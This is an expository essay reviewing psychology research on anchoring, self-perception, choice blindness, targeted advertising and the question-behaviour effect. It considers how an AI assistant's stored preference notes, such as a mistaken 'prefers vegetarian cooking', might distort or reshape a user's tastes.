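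Anchors can also affect what people actually pay. *Anchoring in payment* reports sixteen field studies, with 21,997 people, of sales in which customers chose their own price. Anchors changed payments, and the share of ordinary payments that fell between two anchors predicted the effect better than the dollar difference between them. If nearly everyone pays between $1 and $3, suggesting $1 instead of $3 should matter more than suggesting $8 instead of $20. Low anchors also had more influence than high ones. If ratings behave like payments, which nobody has established, a prediction of two stars might influence ratings more than a prediction of five in a service where most ratings are fours.

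### Predicted ratings beside the stars

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, ran the first well-known experiments on whether a recommender's predictions change people's ratings. In one experiment, users of the film recommender MovieLens rerated films they had rated before. Some saw no prediction, while others saw a "prediction" that matched their earlier rating or was one star above or below it. Users were fairly consistent with their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction, but their new ratings tended to move in the direction of a skewed one.

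The design rules out much of the ordinary learning, because these users had already given an opinion of each film and could not learn from a prediction whether they would enjoy it. But a person who barely remembered a film might still take a low score as a hint that she had not liked it much. She might also defer to the system as a stand-in for other viewers. Cosley and colleagues started from research on conformity.

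They also found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions. People could apparently follow a skewed score on a particular film and still sense that the service was working poorly. In innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, Joseph Konstan, one of the experimenters, said that a company might gain short-term influence by inflating its predictions but might lose trust. Users' suspicion doesn't correct the ratings they have already given, which the recommender will continue to use.

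In two laboratory studies in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), people saw a system's rating for a television programme, watched the programme, and immediately rated it themselves. Their ratings moved towards the system's, and forgetting cannot explain the shift because they had only just watched the programme. A third study used jokes, which are short enough for each person to rate many. The researchers raised or lowered the displayed scores by different amounts and found that people's ratings shifted in proportion to the error in the score.

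The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was. A pure anchor should work whatever its source, as the number from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel did, so these viewers were not just staying near the last number they saw. They seem to have treated the score as a kind of advice about the programme, even though they had just watched it themselves. Adomavicius and colleagues nevertheless describe the score as an anchor for a preference that the viewer constructs when rating.

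A linear effect is easy to write down. Let L be the rating a person would have given with nothing on the screen, S the displayed score and k the strength of the pull. One simple formula for the rating she actually gives is

R = L + k(S − L)

If she would have given 3 stars, the screen shows 5 and k is 0.25, she gives 3.5. A system that knew k could work backwards to her own rating:

L = (R − kS) / (1 − k) = (3.5 − 1.25) / 0.75 = 3

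However, k may differ from person to person. If another viewer ignores the score and gives 3 stars because that is her opinion, the same correction changes her accurate rating to (3 − 1.25) / 0.75, or 2.33. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* found it problematic to correct ratings after people had given them, probably because the effect varies so much between users and items. It also tried to prevent the bias by changing the screen where people enter their ratings.

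Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested several ways of displaying a predicted rating to see whether any would prevent bias. Graphical displays biased people's ratings less than numerical ones did, but no display removed the bias. This fits the idea that a prediction has more influence when it uses the same units as the person's answer, since someone who reads "4.5" can give that number as her own rating. A picture still shows her roughly how much she is predicted to like the programme, which may be why some bias remained.

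The simplest safeguard is to hide the predicted rating until the user has rated the item. This prevents anchoring only if she also didn't see the prediction while deciding what to watch, and systems display predictions mainly to help users decide.

### Whether liking changes or only the answer

All these rating experiments leave open whether the displayed score changed how much viewers liked a programme or only how they rated it. A viewer who sees a 5 and gives 3.5 stars instead of 3 may have come to like the programme more. Or she may like it as much as before but, having seen the 5, think that 3.5 is the right rating for that amount of liking. The displayed score could create a preference in the first case, but in the second it only distorts her report.

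One way to tell them apart is to ask for an answer in different units. A person who merely copies part of a displayed star rating into her own has no reason to pay more. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports experiments in which people saw star ratings for digital songs and then said what they would pay. Randomly assigned ratings changed the prices they gave, and so did real predictions that the researchers had deliberately made too high or too low. The effect persisted when people had to hear a sample of the song just before pricing it. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a talk on this research, likewise describes displayed recommendations as influencing what people will pay.

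The stars' effect on song prices probably came from what the stars meant to people, and not just from the size of the number on the screen. Li and colleagues examined six studies whose anchors used a different scale or dimension from the price, such as a meal at "Studio 17" or "Studio 97". The average correlation in those studies was only 0.14, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.28 when the units matched.

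Higher prices still don't prove that people liked the songs more. The noise experiments included a more direct check. After people had priced the noises, Ariely and colleagues asked 90 of them to rank the five-minute noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. People with high anchors had demanded an average of $5.76, against $3.55 for those with low anchors, but they ranked the noise no worse. In the experiment with three anchors, students chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vice. Among those who started with the low anchor, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of those who started with the high one. With 44 people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Neither test could have picked up a small change in how unpleasant people found the noise, but a large one would probably have shown.

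The anchors changed people's choices as well as the numbers they gave. People with the 50-cent anchor turned down payments that people with the 10-cent anchor accepted, so they heard an average of 2.8 noises instead of 4.5 and earned $1.53 instead of $2.16. For example, the first group ranked silence above "the noise plus 45 cents", while the second ranked it below. On the definition used here, the anchor had manufactured that preference, although it apparently hadn't changed how much people disliked the noise.

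An anchor can also change how much of one unpleasant experience people will accept to avoid another, even when no money is involved. In a further experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink or hear the noise for a set time, which was one minute for some people and three for others. The participants then chose between different amounts of the drink and different lengths of noise, knowing that one of their choices would be carried out. On average, people who had started with one minute would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, while those who had started with three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

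Anchors seem to have most influence over rates of exchange, such as how many cents a noise is worth or how many seconds of noise equal a drink. People rarely have such rates in mind, but they often know which of two things they like better. A star rating has no natural rate of exchange, because people don't trade meals or evenings for stars. The simplest reading of the television and joke studies is therefore that the displayed scores distorted people's reports. The song experiments suggest that displayed scores can also change something with practical consequences. To show that liking itself had changed, researchers would need to find that people who had watched two programmes, and were choosing with no scores on the screen, picked the one whose score had been inflated over one they would otherwise have chosen.

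### From a number to a sentence

The host's assistant displays the sentence "prefers vegetarian cooking" but no score. Whether the findings about numbers apply to it depends partly on why anchors work. Li and colleagues describe two leading theories. According to *anchoring and adjustment*, people take the anchor as a possible answer and move away from it, but not far enough. If the app asks the host to rate a stew from 1 to 5, the note gives her no number to start from. According to *selective accessibility*, considering an anchor brings to mind information that agrees with it, which is close to what query theory predicts about which reasons come to mind first. A sentence could bring such information to mind at least as well as a number.

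If people follow a displayed score more when they think the system is reliable, they may also follow a written description more when they think the assistant knows them well. But the host has better grounds for doubting a description than a viewer has for doubting a prediction of 4.5 stars, because she can remember the friend's visit and see why the note is wrong. The viewer can't tell from the number alone where it came from.

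Some evidence suggests that wording can affect whether people see an experience as good or bad, as well as the price they put on it. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which people did not know whether an experience was good or bad, in some cases even after sampling it. In one, the researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and asked others whether they would listen if he paid them. Students asked the first question then offered money for a reading, and offered more for a longer one. Those asked the second demanded money, and demanded more for a longer one. A professor's poetry reading is an unusual thing to value, though, whereas the host already knows that she can enjoy lentil stew.

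The rating experiments showed people a score for one item, usually for a short time, whereas a preference summary makes a general claim about a person and may stay in her settings for months. None of the experiments tested whether a false sentence about a person's tastes biases her ratings as a false score does. The display study compared numbers with graphics, so it doesn't show whether replacing "4.5 stars" with "you usually love slow-cooked lentils" would reduce or increase the bias.

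A direct test could serve people lentil stew and roast chicken, then randomly assign each person to see a predicted score for the stew, a sentence about their taste for such food, or nothing. Some of the scores and sentences would deliberately be too favourable and others not favourable enough. Everyone would then rate both dishes, say what they would pay for each, and choose one to take home. A week later, they would choose again with nothing on the screen. If the sentence changed only the ratings, it would have distorted what people reported. If it also changed which dish they took home, and they made the same choice a week later, it would have created a preference that outlasted the display.

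## Self-perception and false records of one's own choices

Unlike a predicted film rating, a preference summary describes the person who reads it. The host's note, "prefers vegetarian cooking", is also based on her own behaviour, since she did ask her assistant for seven vegetarian dinners. If people work out what they like partly by looking at what they have done, a record of their past behaviour could change what they think they like, and a misleading record could mislead them about their own tastes.

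### Inferring a taste from one's own behaviour

In 1972 the psychologist Daryl Bem gave a full account of *self-perception*, his theory that people infer their own attitudes from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it, much as an observer would. In his example, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread answers that he must, because he is always eating it. People use such evidence to the extent that "information from internal cues is weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", as Bem put it in an earlier paper (quoted in Greenwald, 1975). The host knows that she enjoys roast chicken without reviewing her shopping, but she might well review it if somebody asked whether she cares about eating less meat.

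Behaviour is weaker evidence of a preference when circumstances explain it. An observer who sees the host ask for seven vegetarian dinners will probably conclude that she likes vegetarian food, unless the observer also knows about her guest. Bem's theory predicts that the host will reason about herself in the same way, so her conclusion should depend on whether she has the guest in mind. Her assistant's note records the requests without mentioning the guest.

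Even a true record can mislead if it brings only some of a person's behaviour to mind. In 1975 Gerald Salancik and Mary Conway gave students a list of statements about religious behaviour and asked which ones were true of them. Some lists described doing these things "on occasion" and others "frequently", and more students could honestly accept the "on occasion" statements. Students given that list agreed with more of the statements and then described themselves as more religious. The two groups presumably had similar pasts, but the wording led them to think about different parts of them.

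Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin used a similar method in 1981 with behaviour that helped or harmed the environment. The method changed how people saw themselves only if their feelings and beliefs about the environment were not very consistent with each other beforehand, as one would expect from Bem's condition about weak inner cues.

### Self-perception, dissonance and anchoring

Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* attributes many of the same results to discomfort. Festinger argued that people feel uncomfortable when they act against an attitude without a good reason, and that they can relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. In 1959 he and James Carlsmith gave students a long session of dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did.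 On Festinger's account, $1 was too little to justify the lie, unlike $20, so the students paid $1 relieved their discomfort by changing their attitude toward the tasks.

Bem thought the discomfort wasn't needed to explain the result. An observer will tend to believe a student who praises a task for $1, but will suspect that a student who praises it for $20 did it for the money. Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part, and their guesses about the students' attitudes followed the same pattern as the students' own ratings.

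Dissonance theory attributes attitude change to discomfort, so it predicts that the change will disappear when people can blame the discomfort on something else. Self-perception theory predicts that the change will remain, because people infer their attitudes from their behaviour. Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested these predictions in *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977). People committed themselves to a position that they either found acceptable or rejected, and some of them could attribute any discomfort to an external stimulus. Among those who could, people who had endorsed a position they rejected changed their attitudes no more than people who had been given little choice, while people who had endorsed an acceptable position still changed theirs. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper concluded that dissonance explains attitude change after people act against their attitudes, and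 self-perception explains it after they act more or less in line with them.

In another proposed test, researchers remind people of their original attitude. According to Greenwald, dissonance theorists expected the reminder to produce more change because it makes the conflict plainer, whereas Bem's theory implies less change because people with their attitude clearly in mind don't need to infer it. Greenwald doubted that tests of this kind could settle the dispute. For example, a reminder might also make the old attitude harder to give up, in which case dissonance theory would predict less change too.

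Both theories have since lost some support. When 39 laboratories asked 4,898 people to write essays, those who freely agreed to argue against their own view did not end up with clearly different attitudes from those given little choice. Festinger and Bem would both have expected free choice to matter. But people who argued against their own view did differ in attitude from people who wrote a neutral essay. Producing arguments for a position may be enough to move people towards it, whether or not they chose to do so.

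Anchoring can occur without discomfort or any belief about one's own past. The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates even though nobody thought it described them. An experimenter can therefore separate anchoring from self-perception by keeping the display the same and changing where people think it came from. If a figure on the screen influences people just as much when they know it is random, anchoring is enough to explain the effect. If it influences them only when they think it reflects their own behaviour, and also changes what they do where the figure is irrelevant, they are probably drawing a conclusion about themselves. To separate anchoring from dissonance, the experimenter can let people blame their unease on something else, which should weaken a dissonance effect but not an anchoring effect.

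The host's note fits Bem's theory better than Festinger's. She finds vegetarian food acceptable, and cooking it for a friend doesn't conflict with anything she believes, so she has little discomfort to relieve.

### Labels from canvassers, teachers and advertisements

Other people can also tell someone what her behaviour means. In a 1973 experiment by Robert Kraut, a canvasser told some donors that they were charitable and gave others no label. When a second charity approached them later, the labelled donors gave more. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* calls a finding of this kind a classic and attributes it to people's tendency to act consistently with who they believe they are.

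Labels can change behavior even when people have done little to earn them. In 1975, Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen had one class of schoolchildren told repeatedly that they were tidy, and another told repeatedly why they should be. The class told it was tidy then littered less than the other, and still did in a later test. Each treatment went to a whole class, so other differences between the classes could explain some of the result.

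An advertisement can act as a label even if it doesn't describe the person who sees it. Advertisers often choose what to show a person based on her browsing, so someone who knows this may take an advertisement for an elegant restaurant as a judgment about her tastes. Summers, Smith and Reczek tested this idea in four studies in *An Audience of One* (2016).

In one study, 188 students spent ten minutes on the internet and then saw an advert for a fictitious restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), every student saw the same advert, but the researchers told some that it matched their browsing and others that it matched characteristics such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. The students then rated how likely they were to buy a discount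 voucher for the restaurant. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* reports average ratings, on a seven-point scale, of 4.18 for browsing, 3.39 for age and gender, and 3.56 for no explanation. The researchers had not matched the advert to anybody's browsing, so the students in the browsing group were responding to a record that did not exist.

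In another study, 197 people saw an advert for an expensive watch and then rated how sophisticated they were. Those who thought the advert had been matched to them averaged 5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.36 for those who did not. People whom the researchers had first prompted to think about sophistication averaged 4.54, so thinking about sophistication explains only a little of the difference.

In *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*, Marsden nevertheless prefers priming as the explanation, meaning that a recent thought tends to bring related ones to mind. He thinks a caption about someone's online activity reminds her of things she has done and makes similar behaviour more likely. The watch study doesn't exclude this, because the prompted group thought about sophistication in general and not about their own past. But Marsden's explanation is close to Bem's,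 since both begin with people looking at their own behaviour.

The effect also extended beyond the product in the advert. People who saw a speaker advertised as environmentally friendly averaged 4.71 on a questionnaire about their green habits if they thought the advert was targeted at them, and 4.44 if they did not. The university reports that people shown the targeted version were also more likely to donate to an environmental cause. This is hard to explain by anchoring, because the advert contains no figure that could raise or lower a donation.

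These differences are modest. Believing that an advert was based on one's browsing added about 0.6 of a point to interest in the voucher, 0.8 to rated sophistication and 0.3 to reported green habits.

Plausibility limited the effect. In the last study, 269 adults said how interested they were in outdoor pursuits, saw an advert that linked hot chocolate with either the great outdoors or the great indoors, and rated how outdoorsy they were. The highest average rating, 6.32 out of 7, came from people who already liked the outdoors and thought the outdoor advert was targeted at them. According to Ohio State University, targeted outdoor adverts had no effect on people who lacked that interest.

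The lowest average, 2.23, came from people with little interest in the outdoors who saw an "accurate" advert and believed it was targeted at them. Similar people who saw the same advert but didn't believe this averaged 3.71. Mobile Marketing Magazine doesn't specify which advert was accurate for these people, but it was presumably the one about staying indoors. If so, they also accepted a label, and it made them feel less outdoorsy.

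The condition therefore protects people only from labels they find implausible. Summers and his co-authors suspected that perceived accuracy matters more than objective accuracy. They noted in The Conversation that people who often search on behalf of others, for gifts or a partner's hobby, may receive less accurate adverts. The host is such a person, but a note about vegetarian cooking would not seem implausible to her, because she remembers asking for the recipes.

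### Swapped photographs, jams and opinions

Students in the restaurant study received a false account of why they saw an advert. In research on *choice blindness*, people make one choice and then receive evidence that they made another, so it is the closest laboratory match to a wrong entry in a preference record.

In the original experiment, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed about 13% of these swaps immediately, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion. Most people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some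 mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

Other laboratories have found higher detection rates, though people still miss most swaps. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34% of the swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of those between sad ones. With neutral faces, 27 of the 60 noticed none of their three swaps.

The effect seen with photographs of strangers also occurs with food and drink. In a study published in 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 shoppers at a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket to choose between two jams and between two teas, then to sample their choice again and explain it. The jars had a compartment at each end, so the researchers could turn a jar over and serve the option the shopper had rejected. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the two flavours were as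 different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

These shoppers tasted the jam they hadn't chosen and still explained why they liked it, so people don't always recognise an error about food when they taste it. But both jams were new to the shoppers. The experiment doesn't show that someone who has eaten roast chicken for years would accept lentil stew as the dish she had picked.

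An altered rating is more like a database entry than a swapped jar is. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people gave ratings on a scale from "sympathetic" to "not sympathetic", and the researchers changed three of each person's answers. The participants detected 40.5% of the 264 changes. Detection rose from 35% on the first change to 47% on the third, which suggests that some people became suspicious with practice. Reversing the meaning of an answer made little difference, as people detected 41.6% of the changes that moved a rating to the opposite side of the scale.

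### What people prefer after accepting the swap

Someone who defends a photograph she did not choose has given a false report, but she may still prefer the face she chose. An experimenter has to ask her again to find out whether her preference has changed. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people have shown an increased preference for the substituted option within seconds of the swap.

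In 2014, Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested later choices and ratings by showing people the same pairs of faces twice in one session. People picked the face they had originally rejected more often after a swap they had failed to notice than after an ordinary trial. Choosing a thing can itself make people like it more, but these people came to favour a face they had turned down. In the terms used here, the first false explanation distorted their reported preference, and the false feedback then manufactured a new one, at least for the length of the session.

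A weakness of that comparison is that people may miss a swap most often when they hardly care which face they get, and they might then change their choice the second time even without a swap. A fairer comparison would include every swapped trial, noticed or not, because the experimenter decides which trials to swap but not which swaps people notice.

Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and others provided stronger evidence in a 2018 study of political opinions. In the first of two experiments, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the researchers secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. One group only checked the altered answers, while the other also gave arguments for them. People corrected only about half of the changes. They rated the same issues again later in the session and a week later.

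Attitudes in both groups had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still present after a week. It was considerably larger among the people who had argued for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. Because the researchers decided who would argue for the false answers, indifference can't easily explain why those people changed more. The result also fits the essay experiments in 39 laboratories, in which arguing for a position seemed to matter more than having chosen to argue for it.

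People with better analytical skills corrected more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not. Caring about a subject may therefore protect people less than one would expect.

An assistant that displays "prefers vegetarian cooking" and asks the host what she likes about it would be asking her to do what the second group did with the political questions. If she answers that lentils are cheap and that she has been meaning to eat less meat, she will have given her own reasons for a preference that the assistant got wrong.

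### Self-descriptions after a talk with GPT-4o

An assistant might also change how people see themselves without describing them. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 American adults chat once with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for five to fifteen minutes. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Before and after the chat, everyone rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. The researchers also had GPT-4o fill in the same scale 100 times and used its average answers as the measure of its personality.

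They measured the distance between a person and the chatbot by adding up the differences on all 20 traits:

D = Σ |sᵢ − aᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the person's rating of herself on trait i and aᵢ is the chatbot's rating, both as fractions of 1. Among people who had talked about personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83. Across the 20 traits, that is a fall from about 21 percentage points per trait to 19, or 0.22 standard deviations. Among people who had talked about impersonal topics, the fall from 4.55 to 4.38 was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.026).

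The chatbot hardly ever told people what they were like, and only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the 20 traits. In the personal group, 72% of people noticed no change in how they saw themselves. People in this group also became slightly more alike, since they had all moved towards the same chatbot.

The shift was small compared with the ordinary variation in people's answers. Across both groups, ratings changed by an average of about 8 points per trait between the two surveys, in either direction, and the net movement towards GPT-4o was a little over 1 point. The cause is also uncertain, because everyone talked to the same chatbot with its default manner. A pleasant conversation about her own life might make a person feel more cheerful and friendly, whoever she has it with. If GPT-4o also rates itself as cheerful and friendly, her ratings will move towards its ratings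 even if its personality had no influence on her. Giving some people a gloomy or abrasive chatbot would show whether their ratings move towards that chatbot's ratings too.

This experiment tested the effect of a conversation, not a stored profile. Participants read no description of themselves, and the chatbot kept no record of them between sessions. The researchers measured personality traits instead of preferences and did not check whether the shift lasted beyond the survey. The result matters for preference records mainly because it suggests another possible cause of changes in how people see themselves. If people describe themselves differently after using an assistant for months, the change may come from its notes, but it may also come from the hours they have spent talking to it.

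### Vague descriptions, polite answers and fading effects

People will agree with almost any description of themselves that is vague and flattering enough. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each one what looked like an individual result. Every student had received the same text, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book. It included the claim that they had a great need for other people to like and admire them. On average, the students rated the text 4.26 out of 5 for accuracy.

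Forer's result is a good reason not to judge a preference summary by whether its subject agrees with it, since nearly anyone would agree with a line such as "enjoys good food but values convenience." But Forer showed that people accept such descriptions, not that the descriptions change them, and many of his students probably believed those things already. His result also applies less clearly to "prefers vegetarian cooking," which is specific enough to be wrong.

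Flattery doesn't explain the advertising results well either. The students who thought the restaurant advert matched their age and gender saw the same compliment to their tastes, but were no keener on the voucher than students given no explanation. In *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) tested unflattering adverts, such as those for weight-loss products and wrinkle creams, on 120 people. The results gave some support to the idea that adverts people believe are personalised can temporarily change how they see themselves, even when the message is unwelcome. Neither participants' self-esteem nor their explanation of why they had seen the advert appeared to change the effect.

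Compliance is harder to dismiss, because participants may guess what the researchers expect. A person who has just heard that an advert for a luxury watch matches her browsing may do so when she is asked to rate her own sophistication. In a choice-blindness experiment, she may see the swap and keep quiet out of politeness or embarrassment. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that about 10% of 87 adolescents were recorded as noticing a swap at the time, but between 55% and 58% said afterwards that they had noticed. Some of them may have been too polite to object, and others may have claimed to have noticed only because the researchers' question hinted at a swap.

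Participants who noticed the altered answers but stayed silent cannot account for the whole effect. People in Strandberg's experiments could correct the altered answers, and they corrected about half. They also rated the issues again a week later, when any wish to avoid an awkward moment with the experimenter should have passed. But some may have remembered the position they had defended and wanted to appear consistent, in which case their reports changed more than their opinions did.

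Most of these experiments measured effects only within a single session. The political attitudes lasted a week and the tidy behaviour continued after the lessons ended, but we can't infer much from either result about whether such effects would last a year. Laboratory effects also have to last without further prompting after participants go home, whereas the host can open her settings and reread the same false sentence as often as she likes.

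### When a false entry takes hold

None of these researchers changed a line in an assistant's memory and followed the user for months, but Petro describes interviews that come close, in which people looked at the interests advertising systems had inferred about them. In one set, by Eslami and colleagues, many people who found wrong interests looked for reasons to justify them instead of concluding that the algorithm was mistaken. In another, by Hautea and colleagues, people often believed that a surprising inference reflected something they had done online, even when they could not remember doing it.

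These people were willing to trust the record over their own memory of their past. People seem most likely to do this when the system really does observe a great deal and the entry concerns something they do without much thought. This willingness also suggests that an entry can seem plausible even when people remember no matching behaviour, as long as they can imagine having done something similar.

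A false entry is unlikely to change a strong and familiar taste. If the assistant had recorded "dislikes chicken", the host would remember years of pleasant chicken dinners and probably delete the line. If the same error concerned a food she had eaten only twice, she would have much less experience to check it against. Chaiken and Baldwin similarly found that people with well-organised attitudes did not revise them after looking at a slanted selection of their own behaviour.

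The host also has more reason to accept a conclusion she thinks came from her own requests than one she thinks came from her age or postcode, as the restaurant advert showed. An assistant that writes "based on your past conversations" above its summary may give useful information about where the summary came from while also making the summary's mistakes more persuasive.

A user might ask an assistant for vegetarian recipes while a vegetarian friend is staying, and the assistant might record that she prefers vegetarian food. Remembering why she asked is her best protection against believing the note, but a year later she may remember cooking lentils without remembering for whom. The requests are still in her chat history and some of the recipes are still in her kitchen, so both now seem to support the note. If the note had read "asked for vegetarian recipes while a vegetarian friend was staying",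 it would have preserved the reason for her requests.

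## Stating and repeating a preference

Creating a preference record could also change a person's preferences, before she ever reads it back. Suppose the host's assistant asks whether she enjoys vegetarian cooking, and she says yes. She types "I love lentils" into her settings, tells her vegetarian friend the same thing, and makes lentil stew again the next week. Psychologists have separately studied answering a question, writing the answer down, telling it to someone and repeating a choice, mostly without any lasting record.

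### Being asked

Asking people how likely they are to buy something can make them more likely to buy it. Morwitz et al. (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, found that people who had answered one question about whether they intended to buy a car or personal computer were more likely to buy one than people who had not. But people who had little intention of buying became less likely to buy the more often they answered. Both effects were weaker among people with experience of the product. Researchers now call the influence of such questions on behaviour the *question-behaviour effect*.

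The results for repeated questions suggest that a question makes people more likely to act on opinions they already hold. Morwitz and Fitzsimons, in *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, tested this on 285 students with five Canadian chocolate bars not sold in the United States. The students read ratings of the bars, and each wrote a sentence or two on why they liked or disliked a particular one. A general question about whether they would try a Canadian bar made them more likely to take a bar if a good opinion of it came readily to mind, and less likely if a bad one did. The question apparently brought existing opinions to mind without creating new ones.

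The wording of the question also matters. In *Intention Superiority as a Mechanism of the Mere Measurement Effect*, Van Kerckhove, Geuens and Vermeir asked some students how likely they were to try one of a set of similar chocolate bars and asked others how they felt about the bars being available. Of the students asked about trying one, 76% then chose the bar they had ranked first, compared with 57% of the others. But when students made two choices in a row, those asked about their intentions picked their favourite less often the second time. The question seems to have prompted a plan that lapsed once they had carried it out, rather than making them like the bar more.

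Asking people about their preferences can also make a record of those preferences look more accurate. MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site, summarises three studies of customers of a French online grocer and of American car and computer buyers. The correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater among people who were surveyed than among people who weren't, whose intentions the researchers estimated. If an assistant asked users about their tastes and then checked its notes against their behaviour, the notes might look more accurate for the same reason.

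The average effect of asking is small, and it is smaller still in the more careful studies. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests on many kinds of behaviour. Small studies with large effects were over-represented, a common sign that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found similar signs. It also separately analysed the six trials whose researchers had registered a plan in advance, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide.

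| Studies | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all 116 tests | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| The same, corrected for missing studies | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 |
| Miles and colleagues, all 43 health trials | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| The 37 trials without a registered plan | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| The 6 trials with one | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

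If behaviour followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 would put the average person who was asked ahead of about 59% of those who were not, compared with about 52% for an effect of 0.06.

The registered trials concerned decisions such as bowel-cancer screening and organ donation, which are very different from choosing dinner. Wood and colleagues found a larger average effect for consumer behaviour, 0.34, but that figure comes from the same literature, with the same studies missing. A single question from an assistant probably has little or no effect on what most users do.

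There is also no agreed explanation for the question-behavior effect. In *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016) sorted the proposed explanations into four families and found some support for each. One proposal was that people act on their answers because answering commits them to it, but a direct test cited in the paper did not support this.

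### Writing it down

The best-known evidence that writing something down commits people to it comes from judgments of fact. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had people judge which of several lines matched another in length, after hearing the other group members all give the same wrong answer. Before hearing the others, some participants wrote their judgment on a sheet of paper that they expected to throw away. Some signed the sheet and expected to hand it in. A third group wrote on a child's "magic pad" and wiped it clean after each judgment, and a fourth wrote nothing.

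People who had written nothing followed the majority most often. Those who had written on paper followed it far less, and those who had used the magic pad fell in between. Signing the sheet made little further difference. Writing therefore seems to have helped people resist the majority even when nobody else would read what they wrote, and it helped more when the words stayed on the page.

The participants were judging the length of a line, which has a correct answer, and they had seen the line for themselves before the others spoke. Someone who writes "I love lentils" may have no equally firm basis for it. The experiment also showed only that participants stuck to their first answer under pressure, not that writing it down changed what they believed. A user with a recorded preference usually faces no group insisting that it is wrong.

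Survey research gives some reason to doubt that answers bind people much in ordinary circumstances. Political scientists often want to record people's opinions before showing them an argument, and they used to worry that people would then defend their first answers. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) describes an influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found that recording opinions first did not bias the measured effect of what people saw next. If a single answer bound people tightly, those who gave one first should have changed their opinions less. But ticking a box in a survey commits people less than writing a sentence about themselves, and the survey does not show them their answer again.

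When writing down an opinion does commit the host to it, recording her usual opinion of lentils could keep her preference stable. If she records her opinion during the week of her friend's visit instead, sticking to it will keep her answers higher than where they would otherwise have settled.

### Telling someone, and giving reasons

People adjust what they say to suit their listeners, and their own opinions can follow, an effect psychologists call *saying-is-believing*. In a 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and William Rholes, students read a description of a man whose behaviour could be seen kindly or unkindly, for example as persistent or stubborn. The students then described him to someone who supposedly either liked or disliked him, and they slanted their descriptions to match that person's attitude. Later they remembered the original text as closer to their slanted version, and their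 own liking for the man shifted in the same direction. Students who expected to write a description but never did showed no such shift.

Later experiments by Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and others found that people's memories shifted toward what they had told a listener when they wanted to share a view of the world with that listener, but much less when they had slanted the message for a reward or for a listener whose judgment they did not trust. The host who tells her vegetarian friend that she loves lentils probably does want to share the friend's view. It is unclear whether anyone feels that way about an assistant. A user might well simplify her tastes for one, just as she shortens a search query, without adopting the simplified version as her own opinion.

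Assistants also ask for reasons, and giving reasons can leave people less happy with what they choose. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. The posters included reproductions of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and humorous pictures of animals. Beforehand, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of those who gave reasons, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the others. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their posters on average.

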